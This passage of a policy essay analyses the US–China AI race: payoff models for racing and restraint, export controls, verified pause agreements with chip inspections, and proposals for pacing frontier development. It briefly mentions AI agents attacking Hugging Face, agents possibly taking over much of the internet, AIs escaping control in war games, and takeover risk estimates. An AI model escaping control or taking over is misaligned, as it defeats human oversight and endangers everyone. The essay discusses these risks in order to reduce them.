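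Arbel and Tokson also think moving faster can help the follower, and point out that DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's o1. But leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. A lead in chips should therefore last longer than a lead in models.

Talk of a race may also help to cause one, because each side treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum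 add that governments have invested relatively little in frontier AI and that researchers still move between the US and China.

Chinese policy partly supports this view. The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 resembles the marathon RAND describes more than a secret sprint to superintelligence, because it concentrates on adoption and targets more than 90% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

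Some Chinese companies are more explicit about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the final aim. American executives make similar statements, so this is evidence of company ambitions rather than a government plan. China's restraint could also reflect a shortage of chips, which would be hard to distinguish from a lack of desire to race.

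The important question for American policy is whether China would be less likely to race if the United States held back. In one version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A country that races alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the American choice didn't affect China's, racing would never leave the United States worse off. Their case for holding back therefore depends on the claim that China would be more likely to race if the United States did.

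Suppose there is a 90% chance that China would race if the United States did. Racing would then be worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 to the United States, and holding back would be better only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese race below 60%. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs are more favourable to restraint. They give each country 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, and give a country that races alone 2. With those payoffs, holding back is better as long as the chance of China racing anyway is below 89%. The thresholds differ mostly because of how much worse winning a race is than avoiding one in each set of payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, but the order of the payoffs alone does not determine whether holding back is better.

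### Would export controls bring China to the table?

Export controls leave the United States in a better position if talks with China fail, which could make China more willing to accept a deal but the United States less willing. Marsh is unsure about the controls for this reason, and opinions within the AI Futures Project vary.

Suppose a deal between the United States and China would produce benefits worth 10 for them to divide. Without a deal, the United States expects to get 4 and China expects to get 3. They can then agree on any split that gives the United States between 4 and 7. The next table shows how changes in these expectations would affect the talks.

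| Situation | US expects without a deal | China expects without a deal | American shares both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before new controls | 4 | 3 | 4 to 7 |
| Controls shift one unit from China to the US | 5 | 2 | 5 to 8 |
| Controls also make the race safer for the US | 6 | 2 | 6 to 8 |
| US leaders become overconfident | 9 | 2 | None |

If a wider lead raises what the United States expects from the race by as much as it lowers what China expects, the United States gets better terms and a deal is no less likely. The room for agreement shrinks when American expectations rise by more than China's fall. If American leaders expect to win almost everything, China cannot offer enough to satisfy them. A shift in advantage could also prevent a deal if the deal's terms were hard to adjust, as they might be if it set the same limit for both countries.

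Marsh therefore expects stronger controls to help most if Washington wants a deal and Beijing is stalling. If both already want one, making the race less risky for the United States could do harm. President Trump recently cited the size of the lead as a reason for not slowing down, which makes American reluctance more of a concern. But China has not shown that it would accept close inspection, so it is too early to say which side would be the main obstacle to a deal.

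Similar doubts apply to other ways of strengthening the American position. The next table gives Marsh's main considerations.

| Measure | How it could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that can resist top state hackers | Much less theft of model weights | China sees less of American progress, which could make a secret leap ahead more likely |
| Preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres | A longer lead, which the US could use to push for a deal | China protects its data centres better or attacks first |
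| Controls on AI chips | Less compute for China if very advanced AI arrives soon | More smuggling, which makes a deal harder to verify, and faster growth of China's own chip industry |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Slower growth of Chinese chip production | China may develop its own equipment sooner |
| A single American government project | Less racing between American developers | More concentrated power, and possibly less competent management |

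Marsh is more enthusiastic about using export controls as an incentive. The United States could allow sales of chips with built-in ways to verify how their owners use them. China would get more compute, which would probably shorten the American lead, but both sides could more easily check compliance with a later agreement.

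## What can the leader do if its lead is too small?

A lead of four to eight months, or about seven weeks for a single company, is too short for most of the safety work the plans need. The leader can still try to get its rivals to slow down with it. If that fails, it can help them build safer systems and prepare the rest of the world for when they catch up. "The leader" here means the United States, except in the part about pacing among companies.

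### A verified agreement with China

In *AI 2040*, the United States proposes a verified agreement in 2029 and China accepts. Daniel Kokotajlo described its four principles to 80,000 Hours:

- Buy time. Neither country lets automated AI research run at full speed, so superintelligence arrives in about 2040 instead of 2030.
- Total research transparency. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, but keep the weights and their customers' conversations private.
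- Diffuse AI broadly. Other companies and countries catch up with the frontier, so that nobody has a monopoly.
- Make progress reversible. If the deal collapses, both sides lose the data centres they built under it.

Under the third principle, the United States would deliberately give up its lead in models but keep a lead in compute. According to Hamamoto, in the scenario the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%.

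Inspectors start with the chips, because only a few factories make them and about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres. Companies first declare any purchase of more computing power than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which costs about $100 million. Within a year, the two governments account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute. They cannot trace about 1% of chip sales. They find half of those chips using satellite images, and offer money and an amnesty for the rest. Meanwhile all new training stops, and each side fits the other's data centres with devices that confirm the centres are only running existing models. Training restarts once better checks are in place.

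Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that 1.5% of a country's chips might stay hidden. Under the square-root rule for research speed, a secret project using those chips would work at about 12% of the speed that the whole stock would allow. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculated such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who expects a small hidden project to reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to do it in months, which makes having no deal look even worse.

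A much more efficient algorithm could undermine this. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that limits on data centres are not enough while researchers can publish whatever they discover, and proposed restricting publication to vetted researchers from both countries. Another replied that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could run it in secret. *AI 2040* tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it relies on openness to make dangerous work visible.

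### What happens if the agreement breaks down

If a deal collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more compute than when they signed it. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and might be only a month away by 2033. The plan addresses this with "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Each country would also build its new data centres where the other could seize them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The owner would presumably destroy its chips before letting the rival take them.

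The interviewer raised an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return, and by then much of its economy might depend on them. A cheat could bet that nobody would accept that loss. Kokotajlo agrees that the loss would be enormous, and wants it to be, so that governments don't threaten each other's compute over lesser disputes such as tariffs. He also concedes that the United States might one day present a plausible safety case and go ahead, betting that nobody would attack. The threat is therefore credible against a project that looks catastrophic, but much less credible against one that is probably safe.

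Davidson would instead stop countries building new data centres but let software improve. If the deal broke down, there would then be no stockpile of compute to race with. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that companies may need extra compute to develop AI safely.

The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that real agreements narrow what the parties can fight over, while the proposed deal mainly gives two powers better information with which to threaten each other. Kokotajlo's account partly supports this. He says that if a Chinese company tried something alarming and its regulator allowed it, Washington would argue, then threaten tariffs, and destroy compute only as a last resort. Neither government would have a veto over ordinary research, but much would depend on regulators' judgement, and their mistakes are Kokotajlo's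 "number one concern".

### Whether both countries would sign

Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably do not take loss of control over AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side, but they might want a deal if they concluded that they could not catch up. He guesses that the United States is less likely to want one, because a country that is ahead tends to think the situation is fine. Chip smuggling is another obstacle, because if Beijing does not know where its own chips are, it cannot prove that it is complying, even if it wants to.

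According to the 80,000 Hours summary, the authors see a 5–20% chance that something like this plan happens, slightly above the 3–15% in Hamamoto's guide. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan does happen, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combining the authors' range with his estimate gives a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. His 15% may be too low, since the authors' individual estimates of an AI takeover under the plan run from 19% to 30%.

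Kokotajlo tells people who call the deal unrealistic that politics can change very fast. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. In about 100 war games that his group has run, the players for the two countries quite often agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually after an AI had escaped, when it was too late.

### Why growing compute makes cheating harder to stop

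A country that secretly resumed work in the third year of a pause could have far more compute than in the first. *Agreements Have a Clock* models this, assuming that the leader is six months ahead and that compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to match the model the leader had when the pause began. If it started cheating after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would therefore be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

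The paper also works out how good the inspections have to be. In its example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time. If the rival does find out in time, both end up racing. With a chance *p* of timely discovery, cheating is worth

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2,

which is less than 2.5 if *p* is above about 32%. As the time for a response shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high.

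| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average months to discovery that would deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 31 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 18 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 |

Better inspections cost more. In this example, neither country would pay for a system that found cheating in less than 18 months on average, so the agreement can last only until month 18.9. Doubling the cost of inspections would rule out an agreement from the start, while halving it would extend the agreement to month 31.8. That is still shorter than the main pause in *AI 2040*, which lasts five years.

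These payoffs are invented, so the dates are only illustrations. In the model, a cheating follower can also use its whole research programme, including the chips it has added during the pause. Under *AI 2040*'s rules, inspectors would watch nearly all of those chips, and a secret project would have only a small stock that hardly grew. The danger would come mainly from a country that threw the inspectors out and used all its chips. Destroying the new data centres would deal with that danger, but Davidson doubts that governments would be willing to do it.

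A lead helps in this model because it gives the leader time to respond to cheating. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, less than the 6.9 months the agreement needs, so neither country would pay for enough inspection. A leader that uses up its lead before negotiating would therefore find an agreement harder to enforce.

An agreement can also allow a longer pause than a lead does. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do, so an agreement adds very little in the first year. A leader that paused alone for a second year would fall behind, but a joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7%. That figure applies only if the danger ends when the first country finishes its system. If the follower then continues developing its own, the risk is 79%.

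### A halt to work on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose stopping dangerous progress altogether. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development could continue without risks such as human extinction. People could keep using existing AI. The agreement would take effect in stages, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead.

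*AI 2040* sketches a similar plan. Companies would move their compute from training to serving customers, roughly doubling the amount of AI available to the public. Research would run at least ten times slower. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are sympathetic to the plan and think it might be better than their own.

*AI 2040* objects to a halt mainly because it would probably collapse within a decade or so. Researchers would have studied only weak systems in the meantime, so the race would restart with less safety work done. Among Alexander's examples from arms control, the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades before the two countries let them lapse, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A halt also stops the open projects while a secret one advances, whereas under *AI 2040*'s preferred plan the open projects can move just fast enough to stay ahead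 of it.

Supporters of a halt can reply that it would be much easier to regulate. Telling whether a company is training a large new model is far easier than telling whether the model is safe, and Kokotajlo's greatest fear about his own plan is that regulators will misjudge safety. He would consider supporting a halt instead if he became convinced that a deal could last for decades. His plan is also built around one decade, so it is of little use to somebody who expects alignment to take 30 years. Nobody has tried either kind of agreement for AI, so the two sides disagree mostly because they judge governments differently.

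### Regulating at home first

*AI 2040* puts the agreement with China before serious American regulation, but Kokotajlo now wishes it had put regulation first. He argues that China would be more likely to take a proposal seriously from a country that had already restrained its own companies. He adds that regulation could start immediately, whereas talks might not finish before AI research is fully automated. *America First*, a Substack post, questions whether the United States needs China's cooperation if no other country can build a frontier model.

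*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) offers four measures, which the government would introduce mostly one after another as it gained experience.

| Measure | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | They can prepare training data in advance and use it later |
| Fixed shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the delay comes while AI is still fairly weak |
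| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if its training ended nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | No more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | The limit is only as good as the assessors, and companies will press them |

The group would prefer a limit on risk if the government could run it well. In its example, such a limit could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group admits that this limit is enormously high by ordinary standards. For comparison, the American aviation regulator allows one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

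China may not match the restrictions. Hamamoto summarises testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September in which Kokotajlo suggested cutting research's share of the leading companies' compute from about half to something like 10%. Under the square-root rule, American progress would fall to about 45% of its full speed. If copying supplied 60% of China's progress, and that contribution faded as the gap closed, an eight-month lead would shrink to under four months after a year and eventually to less than one month. If none of China's progress came from copying, the lead would be gone in about 14 months. The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting the rules as evidence comes in, tightening them if China regulates too and loosening them if China speeds up.

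In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a limit on risk and a rule allowing only older models both reduce the danger from American AI but increase the danger to the world if China keeps racing. Both measures save most of the delay for the end, when AI is most capable and China can catch up with its own system. Fixed shares of compute avoid this by spreading the delay out. The AI Futures Project wants the delay to come late, because time with more capable AI is worth more to safety researchers. That is probably right if China joins in. If it does not, the measure that most reduces the danger from American AI could be one of the worst for the world as a whole.

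### Coordinated pacing among companies

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 (the think tank IFP counts more than 1,300 signatures). The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Someone could sign the letter and still think the companies should go at full speed for now. IFP recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to start preparing ways to verify limits.

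Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it helps to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly a group of AI agents can behave. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

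1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States could follow a coordinated strategy without losing its lead. If the country developed AI at 45% of full speed, it would take about 22 months to gain one extra year. Under the same assumptions about copying, an eight-month lead would by then have shrunk to about two months. His claim about the lead is therefore optimistic unless China also slows down or the United States finds another way to hold China back.

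Amodei discusses China again in a second essay. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China, that it must weigh the fear of China against the need for safety, and that it is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. To restrain China, he backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. So this kind of pacing would spare each company from slowing down alone, but it still depends partly on a lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. For example, Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination.

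Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to give evaluators the same access, in a reply quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls such agreement rare but notes that other forces are still pushing for acceleration. The promises do little to slow the companies, because an evaluator's report of a problem does not stop a training run.

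Critics ask whose interests the plan would serve. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself and keep competitors out.

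How far this criticism applies depends on the design of the limit. If every company had to slow by the same proportion, Anthropic would stay in front. A ceiling on the most capable models would let the others catch up and would hurt the leader most. Expensive audits would burden small newcomers most unless the rules exempted them. Companies could not agree on a limit by themselves. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He now wants Congress to legislate, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, but Congress had not passed such a limit by early December.

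### Sharing safety methods and preparing for rivals to catch up

If rivals will catch up anyway, the leader can try to make the rivals' systems safer. The AI Futures Project's rule on published safety research would do this almost automatically, because Chinese developers could read the results too. In the earlier example of two developers, halving the follower's risk helped more than eliminating the leader's remaining risk.

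However, safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. A better way of getting a model to follow instructions also makes a better product, so publishing it would shorten the lead. The AI Futures Project would start by applying its rule to only 5% of compute. It would also let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and have auditors check what they withhold. The leader would still lose some of its lead, but less than if it had to publish everything.

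A rival may also ignore published safety methods. Publication spares it from inventing them, but using them still incurs the safety tax, so the leader has reason to combine sharing with verified commitments. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause stays workable for 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if the follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research.

Sharing security methods is more awkward for governments, because techniques that protect a Chinese company's weights from criminals also protect them from American spies and saboteurs. A government has good reason to share these methods if it mainly fears theft by third parties, but it will not want to if it plans to sabotage its rival.

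The leader can also prepare for dangerous abilities to spread. Kokotajlo wants heavy investment in defences against terrorists who use AI, and thinks society can manage most such misuse. The exception is biological weapons, where he thinks attackers may keep an advantage over defenders, which is one reason his plan keeps model weights private. Anthropic and OpenAI's handling of the weaknesses they found in cryptography shows how a warning can help rivals without arming them. Anybody, including a Chinese bank, can move to the newer standards without knowing how the attack works. But defences against human attackers are of limited use against a superintelligence that has escaped its developer's control.

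### Diplomacy in December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI's dangers, but neither government has announced a limit on AI development or agreed to let the other inspect its data centres. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) thinks the September debate about slowing down was as much about competition with China and deadlock in Washington as about safety.

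Britain is trying a wider forum, the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction.

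The compact's announced subjects include neither a limit on the speed of development nor an inventory of chips, so it would be much weaker than any of the agreements above. Disclosing incidents could still help. Kokotajlo thinks more cases like the Hugging Face attack might persuade China's leaders to take loss of control seriously. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, which is the opposite of the order Kokotajlo favours.

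Governments could prepare for inspections before they agree on any limits. Alexander expects the monitoring devices to take one or two years to develop, but the United States could probably pause alone for only 6 to 12 months. If work on the devices began only when the pause started, China could catch up before they were ready. Kokotajlo estimates that the first set would cost less than $10 billion. The two countries could start building them without trusting each other or even negotiating.
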